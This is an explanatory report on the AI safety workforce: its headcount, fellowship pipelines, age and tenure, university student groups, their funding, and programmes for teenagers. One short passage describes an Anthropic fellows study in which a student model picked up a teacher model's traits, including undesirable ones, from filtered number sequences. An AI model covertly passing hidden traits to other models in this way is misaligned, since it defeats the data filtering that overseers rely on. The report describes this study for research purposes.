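# Age, elite education and socioeconomic background of AI safety researchers

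## What counts as AI safety research and how people enter it

AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. A system could cause harm by pursuing goals nobody gave it, or people could use a capable system to break into computer networks or make a pathogen. Alignment, the best-known part of the field, is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The workforce is small and mostly young, and many of its members hold quantitative degrees from selective universities.

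The research tracks of MATS, the field's best-known fellowship, give a fair picture of the daily work. (A fellowship is a temporary, usually paid and full-time research placement under a mentor.) Researchers in the empirical track run machine-learning experiments on models. Their work includes interpretability (searching for the computations inside a model that produce its answers), evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) and control (designing safeguards that hold even if the model works against them). Theorists study the mathematics and philosophy of agency. Governance researchers work on regulation, institutions and the technical means of enforcing rules. Smaller tracks cover forecasting, the security of the hardware and software that AI runs on, and biological risk. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career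 technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, estimates that more than 80 percent of full-time technical researchers do empirical work.

The edges of the field are less settled. SPAR, a part-time research programme, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. About 58 concerned alignment, evaluations and control, and about 45 concerned policy, but six were on the welfare of AI systems and seven on the philosophy of AI. When OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in 2026, its priorities included ethics and privacy-preserving methods as well as robustness and the oversight of AI agents. A university researcher who works on privacy would count under OpenAI's list but probably not under a definition centred on catastrophe, so any headcount depends partly on the definition used.

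Four kinds of employer hire these researchers. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have teams that study the safety of their own models. Nonprofits do much of the independent work. METR and Apollo Research evaluate models, Redwood Research specialises in control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) works on policy. University safety researchers mostly work in individual professors' groups, though there are a few larger centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments were the last to start hiring, with the UK's AI Security Institute dating from 2023 and the European AI Office from 2024.

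Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, supplied many of the field's early staff and much of its early money. The link persists through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with roots in the movement. It probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026).

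### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, counting two half-time employees as one. Of these, 600 did technical work and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The author looked for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and judged how many of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), by the same author, estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical people for 2022.

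Of the roughly 600 people on the technical list, 90 work at Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) or Meta (5). About 130 work in university groups and another 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute. By these figures, more than half of the technical workforce works at nonprofits and small companies, few of which have more than 20 people.

The field probably grew more slowly between 2022 and 2025 than the two totals suggest. They imply that it nearly tripled, but a doubling is the safer estimate. The author's growth curves, fitted to the yearly data, give annual growth of 21 percent for technical staff and about 30 percent for non-technical staff. Projecting back from 2025 at those rates gives roughly 340 technical and 230 non-technical people in 2022. The technical figure is close to the old count of 300, but the non-technical one is more than twice the old count of 100. Much of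 the apparent growth in policy and advocacy work may therefore come from a longer list of organisations.

Readers of the post pointed out that the figure omits people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it covers people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, whereas many academics do the same work under another label. The same commenter named Chinese institutes as a notable gap and put the Berkeley centre's own technical staff at about 18, against 10 in the list. The figure also overcounts in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the governance of very advanced AI. The author accepted the main objection and agreed that employment at safety organisations is only a proxy for the size of the field. MATS is listed with 20 people, presumably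 its staff, so most fellows in training are probably also missing from the 1,100.

The 2025 headcount has no reliable update for 2026. In late April 2026, Zurek collected about three years of posts and documents on hiring and training, and listed a current headcount among the things that somebody ought to publish. For the AI companies alone, the columnist Olson (2026) gave a rough estimate in March. She wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people who focus on safety there might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The 2025 technical and non-technical lists together have 110 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Either the teams have grown quickly or, more likely, one count includes more kinds of job under "safety" than the other.

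### From a first course to a job

According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory updated in November 2026, mentored research programmes are the most common route into a research role for people outside the field. These programmes come in the middle of a longer sequence, which is easiest to follow through an imaginary computer science undergraduate.

Students first meet the subject in student-run AI safety clubs at their universities, which offer reading courses, small projects and career contacts. These groups reach many students at little cost. Zurek notes that Kairos, which supports them, had only three employees until the spring of 2026. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes the scheme through which Kairos gives organisers money and mentoring. Only groups focused on AI safety or AI policy can apply, so these groups and effective altruism groups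 now have separate funding. Students without a local group can take an online course from BlueDot, a training organisation whose introductions to AI strategy and technical AI safety last five and six days respectively. At this stage students gain an overview of the field and some acquaintances, and a BlueDot certificate also helps a little with the next application.

Many entrants next build technical skill by working through the material of ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that covers the basics of deep learning, the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) and interpretability. ARENA pays for participants' travel and accommodation, and people who don't get a place can use the curriculum for free. According to the *Roadmap*, mentors in later programmes often assume that applicants know this material.

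Our student now needs work to show, and a part-time research programme is the usual place to produce it. SPAR pairs beginners with experienced mentors from companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes for three months of remote work. It requires no earlier research and takes 5 to 20 hours a week, so participants can fit it around a degree or a job. The project should produce a paper, a dataset, a benchmark or at least a public write-up. The *Roadmap* treats a paper at a leading machine-learning conference as the best result and says it may take several such projects in a row to get one. The student also gains a mentor who can vouch for them. MATS asked candidates for its winter 2026 cohort for two references, according to one applicant's log, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), and a mentor who has watched someone work for three months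 is an obvious choice. Occasionally, a participant gets a job offer at this stage. In *Research program for AI risks*, on SPAR's website, one participant reports being offered an AI safety role at Google before the project had finished.

More often, a full-time fellowship follows. The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Each fellow has a mentor, a computing budget and a research manager who helps to plan the project and remove obstacles. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and more than 80 percent of them get it. On anecdotal evidence, the *Roadmap* estimates that the median successful applicant has one first-author paper in the main programme of a leading conference, or something equivalent. It describes these fellowships as effectively researcher jobs.

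Fellows at Anthropic studied an effect they named subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, but only when both models started from the same base model. Undesirable traits passed between models in the same way, even after the fellows filtered the data.

Fellowships also help people find colleagues. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and now runs Apollo Research, says on the MATS website that Apollo would almost certainly not exist without the programme, because founders need to know and trust one another before they start an organisation.

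Many fellows go on to work in AI safety. MATS states that 75 percent of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Company fellowships can also serve as long trial periods. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's first cohort joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that about 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls the result directional. AI tools extracted part of the data, Clay decided by eye what counted as AI safety, and people who left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship on their profile.

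### How typical the sequence is

In Clay's profiles, fewer people move through the programmes one step at a time than the guides imply. Only 12.4 percent of all fellows, and 15.1 percent of those at MATS, had done another fellowship first. The 218 MATS profiles included 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp (another part-time programme) and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. Clay acknowledges that these are undercounts, since people tend to leave less selective programmes off their profiles. Even so, a large share of fellows seem to have come from a degree, a doctorate or a job without doing an earlier programme. The *Roadmap* allows for this, advising machine-learning researchers who already have several publications to skip the lower steps and apply to the top fellowships or straight to jobs.

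Some fellows do more than one fellowship. In Clay's data 11.1 percent of fellows did another, and at ERA, a ten-week programme in Cambridge, 20.2 percent did. One of the people in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* has a doctorate in alignment from King's College London and had already completed two technical fellowships. Reasons unrelated to talent prevent some candidates from doing even one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions visas, location, timing and money. The *Roadmap* estimates that the median career changer takes a year or more to enter the field.

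People enter policy careers in a similar way but face different obstacles. Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for governance work and guesses that they train several hundred fellows a year. The jobs require living in Washington or Brussels. Some also require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and employers often expect a government internship, because people learn little about how a ministry or legislature works by reading. GovAI and ERA are as closely linked as MATS and SPAR, with 13 direct moves between them in Clay's data.

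### The flow in 2026

Fellowships have grown faster than any published measure of the field itself. SPAR's spring 2026 round had about 50 percent more projects than the previous round, and MATS added an autumn cohort so that it could run three cohorts a year. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026 and reports that many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Both figures deserve some caution because the acceptance rates come from Zurek's own, then unpublished, research and the total is not broken down by programme or length.

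Other sources give somewhat higher acceptance rates. The *Roadmap* estimates 3 to 10 percent for full-time fellowships and about 5 percent for MATS in summer 2026, while the applicant who kept the log had heard 8 percent for the previous winter. Anthropic was more selective, taking 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, or at most 1.6 percent. SPAR admits about 20 percent of those who apply to three to five of its projects. A determined candidate's chance of finding a place somewhere must be higher than these rates, since the same people apply to many programmes.

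The total is harder to reconcile with the size of the field. Two thousand fellows is nearly twice the entire 2025 workforce of 1,100 counted in the forum post. If four in five stayed, as Clay's rough figure for nine established programmes suggests, the 2026 fellows alone would add at least 1,600 people, and growth of 20 or 30 percent a year would be far too low an estimate. Double counting explains part of the gap, since about a fifth of the fellows in Clay's data had done more than one programme. Lower retention may explain more of it. Zurek doubts that the true rate is much above 80 percent and sees several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short and remote programmes.

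## How young the workforce is and why

The best direct evidence on the age of alignment researchers comes from a survey that AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, ran in early 2024 with about 125 respondents. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that a majority were under 30 and roughly 40 percent had two or more years in the field. Nobody appears to have published a comparable age survey in 2025 or 2026.

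### Who answered the survey

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish and argue. It offered to donate $40 for each eligible person who took part. A university researcher who never reads the forum would probably not have seen the invitation.

One reader of the results had abandoned the questionnaire because it was long and had many compulsory questions. The reader guessed that those who finished were mostly junior, often without a full-time job in the field, and that the leaders among them ran young organisations with little money. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. The company added that a $40 donation for 15 minutes comes to $160 an hour, so even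 busy people had a reason to finish.

The reply answers only part of the objection. An employer appears on the list even if only one employee took part, and a stipend from a training programme presumably counts as funding. The donations may also be a sign that many respondents were recent trainees. Respondents chose the recipients, and $2,520 of the $3,720 went to AI Safety Camp and MATS, which both train newcomers.

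But not everyone in the sample was a beginner, as 18 percent said that they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. That is about the share one would expect, because organisations in the field are very small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the source of the headcount of 1,100, lists 604 technical staff at 67 active organisations, or about nine each. One or two leaders per organisation would make up 11 to 22 percent of those staff. The survey probably still leans towards newcomers, so a cautious estimate is that around half of alignment researchers were under 30 in 2024.

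Figures from MATS fit this. Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-director, puts the median fellow's age at 27 in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The youngest fellows are 18, the minimum age, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. Fellows are mostly just entering the field, so the workforce as a whole should be a few years older.

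### Effective altruists and other AI researchers

The EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, is a larger but indirect source. Its 2,078 respondents in 2024 had a median age of 31 and a mean of 32.4. In 2014, the median was 25 and the mean was 27.4.

These figures are only a proxy, since most effective altruists do not work on AI safety. There is no register of the movement to check the sample against, and the survey's organisers suspect that less involved people are less likely to respond. The proxy probably makes safety researchers look a little too old. AE Studio ran a similar survey alongside its alignment survey, covering about 250 effective altruists outside technical alignment, and most of them were over 30.

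Of the 1,652 EA Survey respondents who named at least one university they had attended, almost 30 percent had been to one ranked in the top 25, and almost 80 percent to one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. Respondents could name up to five universities, so those who had attended several were more likely to be counted in the top 25. The movement has also done more outreach at these universities than elsewhere. The figures show that effective altruism draws heavily on selective universities, but they don't measure the share among safety researchers.

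Impressions are less reliable than either survey. A visitor to an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area guessed that the average attendee was in their mid-20s. Respondents to the 2025 event's feedback form had a mean age of 30 and a median age of 29.

AI researchers in general are a more informative comparison group, because AI safety researchers could be young largely because the whole field of AI is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about machine consciousness, gives the ages of 541 AI researchers. Of these, 68 percent were 35 or younger, compared with 32 percent of the members of the public who answered the same survey. Almost 60 percent of the researchers were aged 26 to 35. If ages were spread evenly within that band, about a third were under 30 and the median was about 33. Alignment researchers therefore seem to be younger than other AI researchers,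 but only by a few years. Both groups are much younger than the adult population.

### How growth keeps a field inexperienced

Tenure, the number of years a person has worked in the field, depends mainly on how fast the field grows, as a simple model shows.

Suppose that a field of N people grows at a constant rate g and that people leave at a constant rate d. To keep growing it must replace everyone who leaves and add more, so it takes in (g + d)N people a year. Now go back *a* years. The field was smaller by a factor of e^(−ga), and so was its intake. Of the people who joined then, a share of e^(−da) remains today. Multiplying the three terms and dividing by N gives the density of people with tenure *a*:

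f(a) = (g + d) · e^(−(g + d)a)

Tenure follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(g + d), so the share of people with at least *a* years is e^(−(g + d)a). Growth and departures have the same effect on tenure because both raise the proportion of recent arrivals.

If technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, g is ln 2 ÷ 3, or 0.23. The assumed departure rate is 0.05, or about one person in twenty each year. The table gives the result and some alternatives used later in this discussion.

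| Assumption | g + d | Mean tenure (years) | Two or more years | Ten or more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, d = 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 90% | 61% |
| Growth of 21 percent a year, d = 0.05 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 62% | 9% |
| Doubling in three years, d = 0.05 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 57% | 6% |
| From 30 to 600 people in ten years, d = 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 50% | 3% |
| Rate needed to match AE Studio's 40 percent | 0.46 | 2.2 | 40% | 1% |

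With the same departure rate and no growth, most people would have at least ten years of experience. With the field doubling every three years, only one in seventeen would. Members of individual teams can be newer still. Kidd says that Anthropic's alignment science team is tripling each year. At that pace, at most one in nine members could have been on the team for two years, even if nobody had left.

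AE Studio's respondents had even less experience than the model predicts. Forty percent had two or more years, compared with a predicted 57 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error for a random sample of 125 is about nine percentage points. Either turnover in the field is faster than the model assumes or the sample is unrepresentative.

For departures alone to explain this, d would need to be 0.23, the same as g, so a fifth of the field would leave every year. Clay found that about 80 percent of former fellows still worked in AI safety, so such a high rate is hard to believe, even allowing for the gaps in that data.

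Faster growth is more plausible, because the headcount method understates past growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. One commenter who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people in the whole field doing this kind of research, and the author agreed that the estimate of about 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 600 in ten years gives g = 0.30 and lowers the share with two or more years to 50 percent, which closes less than half of the gap.

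Growth of about 50 percent a year would close the rest of the gap. Applications to MATS have been rising at roughly that rate, according to Kidd, so it might fit a sample with many aspiring researchers. But only 63 percent of a population growing that fast would be past their first year, compared with the roughly 75 percent that AE Studio reported.

AE Studio's two figures do not fit any constant growth rate. Together they imply that about 25 percent of respondents had been in the field for up to a year, 35 percent for between one and two years, and 40 percent for longer. In a steadily growing field the newest group should be the largest, but here it is smaller than the group that arrived the year before, in 2022 or early 2023. Perhaps the field recruited an unusual number of people in that period, or people in their first months did not yet think of themselves as alignment researchers and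 so did not take the survey. In either case, the 40 percent figure is a poor guide to the field's long-run growth.

Researchers in a newer sample had more experience. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, most of them found through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. The survey asked about education, employer and country but not age. Respondents had a mean of 4.4 years of experience, with ten or more years counted as ten, and 85 percent had at least two years.

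Two features of the design push these figures up. Among conference attendees, Bo and colleagues contacted only those with some research record, such as a published paper or a senior post, which excluded many beginners. The question also covered research "on AI or AI-related topics", so a machine-learning researcher who moved into safety last year could count their whole career. Even so, only 6.5 percent reported ten or more years, and this scarcity of veterans is one reason the field is short of senior researchers.

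Tenure may have fallen further in 2026. Zurek expects at least 2,000 fellows this year. If half of them joined a workforce the size of 2025's, nearly half of the field would have less than a year's experience.

### Why an inexperienced field is also a young one

The average age of people in a field is their average age at entry plus their average tenure, so short tenure alone does not make a workforce young. With a mean tenure of 3.6 years, a field whose recruits average 26 has an average age of 29.6. If recruits averaged 45, the average age would be 48.6, with the same average experience in the field.

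People new to AI safety can also bring experience from other fields. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, and about how long they had spent in their main area of expertise. The most common answer was 5 to 10 years. Most respondents' main area was machine learning or computer science, so this is weak evidence of how long they had worked in safety.

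The mean age of respondents to the effective altruism (EA) survey rose from 27.4 in 2014 to 32.4 in 2024. The 2024 respondents had first got involved at 26.7 on average, 5.7 years earlier. The earliest cohorts joined at about 25, so the typical respondent in 2014 had been involved for only two or three years. Longer involvement therefore explains about three years of the increase, and later entry explains most of the rest. Recent joiners were about 28 on average when they got involved. Some of the change may reflect who responded, since the 2024 survey had far fewer respondents than the 2022 survey.

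The AI safety workforce would age in the same way if its growth slowed. As long as it keeps growing at a steady rate and recruiting people of the same age, its average age will stay the same, so AE Studio's 2024 finding could still be roughly right.

The recruits are young partly because they come from AI research and computer science degrees, where most people are young already. Student groups and fellowships add to this by looking for people at the start of their careers.

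Junior researchers may also be easier to persuade. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Respondents with five or fewer years of experience were more sympathetic to alignment research than more experienced respondents, and saw greater risks in machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, formed the same impression after talking with more than 100 academics.

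It is harder to say how much this affects recruitment. The comparison looked at one characteristic at a time, and concern was also higher among people who had thought a lot about such machines and people who had studied in North America. Junior researchers may have been more concerned because they had come across the arguments more often. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in the same period and found that only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment. No one tracked whether the sympathetic respondents changed jobs. Even if junior and senior researchers were equally sympathetic, recruits would probably still be younger, because a doctoral student can pick a new topic more easily than a professor whose grants and students are tied to an old one.

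Kidd says the workforce is also young because its tools are so new that nobody has decades of practice with them. Young people who have used each tool since its release can be better with it than older colleagues. In the same answer, Kidd says employers have a "huge demand for people with more experience".

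## Recruiting undergraduates and school pupils

Employers want experience, but field-builders (people who recruit, train and fund others for AI safety) put much of their effort into university students. A few programmes start with pupils as young as 13. This effort succeeds only if enough of these young people go on to work in AI safety and are ready in time to be useful.

### A year in a university group

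The student groups at Harvard and MIT describe their methods in unusual detail in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. By their own account, they were a single circle of about 15 students at the start of autumn 2022, meeting weekly to read alignment papers. Three months later there were two large organisations, and more than a dozen organisers were each spending over ten hours a week on them.

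The organisers began the year by advertising on the mailing lists and course sites of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and by asking well-connected students to message their friends. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that is also extremely important. This pitch probably reaches students whom a moral appeal would put off, though students who join out of technical interest may also leave for better-paid technical work elsewhere.

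The next step is an introductory course. The groups call it a fellowship, but it is an unpaid weekly reading group. More than 230 people applied in autumn 2022, about 130 enrolled in 13 sections, and about 60 were still attending near the end of term. Most of the section leaders were doctoral students, and all but one had done research on the topic they taught. The organisers expanded a syllabus by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings, so that participants could eat and do all the reading during the sessions. They found that people understood the papers much better this way and had more to say about them.

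Many participants liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left. The Harvard and MIT organisers therefore planned to introduce technical material sooner. Organisers at Georgia Tech have since drawn nearly the opposite lesson and are moving their course away from technical papers, towards strategy and the case for working on AI safety. This may be because their students differ. Harvard's technical course expects participants to know the basics of machine learning, according to the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* page of the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), as the Harvard group is now called.

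MIT lost more of its participants than Harvard did. The organisers suspected this was because MIT's course started late, fewer friends took it together and, above all, it had no office. Harvard held almost all its meetings in one convenient place, while the MIT sections met in classrooms all over campus. MIT now has an office too. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, the autumn 2026 course runs for eight weeks from the end of September. Sections of about ten people meet in the office over dinner, with two facilitators and no homework. Anyone can apply, but MIT students get preference.

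People who have finished the course can apply for membership, which comes with round-the-clock office access, computing power, weekly research discussions and technical training from the ARENA curriculum. The two groups also hold a weekend retreat each semester. The two retreats in autumn 2022 drew 85 people, including guests from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, and several participants at each said they were significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. They said this just after an exciting weekend, so it is weak evidence of what they did later. The contacts may matter more, since MIT AI Alignment tells applicants that fellow members become "collaborators, references, and future colleagues", and fellowships ask for references.

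Research projects are the hardest thing for a group to provide, because few campuses have enough supervisors. Harvard and MIT paired 20 students with mentors in 2022 but started in late October, and most of the students did little research that term. One organiser guessed that almost none of them had previous research experience. The organiser had told students that some of the projects were unlikely to help alignment and were mainly a way to learn.

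Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had similar trouble. According to *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective*, the group expected only two of six projects led by its own organisers to produce anything publishable, and only two of the roughly 40 participants in its self-study groups for technical skills still work with it. The organisers now concentrate on a few motivated people, whom they meet one to one, recommend for projects and refer to fellowships. One of them, Parv, met an organiser at a dinner, began helping to run the group within about a week, later completed a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR.

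### Who pays for the groups

Nearly all the money for dinners, offices and retreats has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2022 it launched a "university organizer fellowship" that paid people to run student groups on effective altruism, AI safety and related subjects. Bergal and Zabel, who explained the programme for the foundation, thought that the quality of the organisers made a large difference to how many promising people a group helped. They thought raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it made a very strong group five percentage points more likely. They had offered funding to 47 of the first 78 organisers they assessed.

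They also had misgivings. Good pay might attract people who did not share the foundation's aims, and outsiders might think the spending frivolous.

The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over the previous year and a half, many of them led by students paid by the foundation. The same article mentions "dozens" of clubs with the foundation's support, so 20 may be too low. Student leaders in the programme could receive as much as $80,000 a year, plus health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

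The headline figure of $80,000 was the top of the range in Open Philanthropy's published terms for an undergraduate organising full-time in the United States, so it gives the wrong idea of what a typical organiser earned. Part-timers received a proportionate share. Group expenses were commonly $2,000 to $40,000. By late 2024 the usual rate for part-time undergraduates was $21 to $27 an hour, or $6,300 to $8,100 for ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year.

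The critics in the article were more worried about what the money funded. Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said talk of rogue AI had "hijacked" the conversation, at the expense of people AI already harms. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation, replied that those harms also deserved a robust response, but that few others were paying attention to the more speculative risks.

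A separate worry is that the groups narrow what students learn. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on threats to human survival, described the online forums where students read and discussed alignment work as an "alternate universe" that cut out the academic world. A student-led seminar on AI safety at Stanford counted for course credit, which supports his point. But Edwards also said that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment as a regular computer science class. Georgia Tech's group has also drawn in academics, with at least six professors promising to contribute to a research centre for AI safety. The narrowing seems most likely where no professor works on the subject, because students there depend on the group's reading list.

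The foundation stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate organisers at the end of 2024. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, called the decision difficult. Organisers had told the foundation in surveys that stipends motivated them and let them work more hours, and a few could not have organised without the money. They had also said that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments. Rose concluded that organisers, who already had unusual ideas to explain, should not also have to defend their pay.

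One commenter thought it was a mistake to give up cost-effective spending in order to look frugal. Another asked for an exception for students in financial need, because unpaid organising favours those with family money. The foundation kept its stipends for graduate students because it considered their time more valuable and paying them seemed less odd.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed over most of its funding of AI safety groups to Kairos, which it thought could give organisers more active help. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship pairs each organiser with a more experienced one and pays for "everything from compute to speaker events to pizza" (*Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*). Undergraduates still get no stipend. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its programmes for two years, and it plans to hire regional organisers who would each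 look after several groups.

The handover therefore changed who administers the money but not where it comes from. The Harvard and MIT groups depend on the same source. According to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024), they received a $1.17 million grant for operating costs in October 2024. Bergal and Zabel had encouraged other organisations to support groups, arguing that several strong organisations are better than one. Several now do, but they share a single donor, so most student groups would be in difficulty at once if Coefficient Giving withdrew its support.

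### How many groups there are

No one seems to have published a worldwide count of university groups for 2026. The best guide is the number of groups that Kairos supports. In an earlier job advertisement, Kairos put its network at about 50 groups worldwide, and in autumn 2025 it had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. It now supports more than 100 organisers a semester. If there are still about 1.3 organisers per university, that means nearly 80 universities, not counting those whose groups Kairos doesn't support.

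Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. They argue that the main obstacle is finding a founder who has heard of AI safety without a campus group to introduce it, knows that funding exists and is willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus. With funding from Kairos, they are now looking for such students at Duke, the University of Pennsylvania, Howard and about three dozen other universities. Most of the universities on the list are selective.

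### Programmes for school pupils

The Atlas Fellowship made by far the largest payments to teenagers. In 2022 it offered about 100 pupils aged 14 to 19 a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer programme. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry, and the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, contributed another $5 million. In their announcement, the founders complained that talented pupils spent their free time "rowing to get into Harvard" and otherwise trying to look impressive. They wanted to give such pupils the means to start on important problems straight away.

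Applicants first took a 30-to-60-minute test, then spent two to five hours on short written answers. One question was whether aliens would get more pleasure from human cooking or from human music. Those who passed had at least one video interview. In the first year, 111 fellows from 18 countries attended 11-day programmes that covered AI, reasoning and personal growth.

In *Atlas Fellowship*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a former applicant asked why teenagers needed so much money. The critic put the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow and suspected that $5,000 would have attracted equally good applicants. Friends in the programme had told the critic that many fellows' parents could pay for university anyway. The critic had attended SPARC, a free summer programme that teaches pupils tools for reasoning, and pointed out that SPARC and a similar programme, ESPR, had found talented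 teenagers for nearly a decade without large scholarships.

Some commenters defended the money. One researcher recalled losing time to dull software jobs and maths tutoring, and thought $50,000 would have given them real freedom. But the scholarship was for educational expenses, as another commenter noted, so it could not have given much freedom of that kind. There was stronger evidence against the charge that fellows were already well off. A fellow reported that one of the founders had polled 50 to 60 of them. Seven said their parents were paying for everything, nine had a full scholarship from elsewhere, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. Many fellows could therefore use the money, though Atlas might have found them by offering less.

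Atlas cut the award to $10,000 for 2023 and closed in November of that year. It gave three reasons in its closing letter (Atlas Fellowship, 2023): funders were unlikely to pay for its planned growth (FTX had collapsed a year earlier), the programme had succeeded "to a lesser degree" than its co-founder had hoped, and the co-founder and other staff thought they would do more good working on AI safety themselves.

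Two programmes now reach far more teenagers for much less money. Leaf runs five-week online courses, one on AI and the others on ethics, biology and history. It selects applicants using puzzles and questions about doing good, and those it accepts score on average at the 91st percentile of adults. Leaf used to accept only pupils in the UK, but its winter 2026 round drew 3,901 applications from more than 90 countries. It enrolled 368 of the applicants, and 87 percent of those enrolled earned a certificate. Unlike Atlas, Leaf charges parents who can pay, and about 40 percent of families pay nothing. Tuition covered the direct costs of the course.

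Non-Trivial, which has joined Leaf under one charity, focuses on research projects. It accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants to its introductory programme in early 2026, and 137 teenagers from 26 countries to its summer fellowship. Non-Trivial and Leaf report that the fellowship awarded $21,000 in project grants and $42,000 in scholarships for the winners, plus a small pool of special prizes. This averages a few hundred dollars per participant. Carina Initiatives is now the main funder of both Non-Trivial and Leaf, so they don't depend on Coefficient Giving as the university groups do.

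Pressure on minors remains a concern even when payments are small. A 15-year-old who hears from impressive adults that AI might kill everyone, and that gifted people should do something about it, may be frightened or feel obliged to take up a career before trying anything else. Non-Trivial reports that it received no complaints, through its feedback forms or its anonymous form, of harm from the content, the ideology or other people in its introductory programme. This is reassuring about obvious mistreatment, but about a fifth of those accepted did not finish and may not have filled in a form, and regret about a career choice would take years to appear. Leaf's courses on biology and history give pupils other directions, but Leaf also counts it as a success that graduates rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 out of 10, up from 4.7 in the previous round.

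### What early recruitment yields

One argument for recruiting people early is that someone who takes up AI safety at 20 could work on it for 40 years and would have many chances to recruit others. Young people have also made fewer commitments. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv recommend approaching first-year students at Georgia Tech because most of them have not yet decided what they want to do.

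Early contact is also cheap. Non-Trivial spent about $300,000 on two programmes with a total of 542 completions, or roughly $550 per completion. By the critic's estimate, one Atlas fellow cost as much as 150 of these completions. But early contact matters only if it leads to work in AI safety, and the evidence on that is more limited.

Georgia Tech has published the most useful figures for a single group. Its introductory courses accepted 169 people in 2025–26, of whom 70 were undergraduates. About half of the people on the technical course dropped out, compared with 15 percent on the policy course. More than 15 members obtained a paid fellowship or a full-time job that year, or about one for every eleven people accepted. This ratio is a rough guide, because some of those members had probably joined in earlier years and many of the placements were temporary. The group also called the year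 an outlier.

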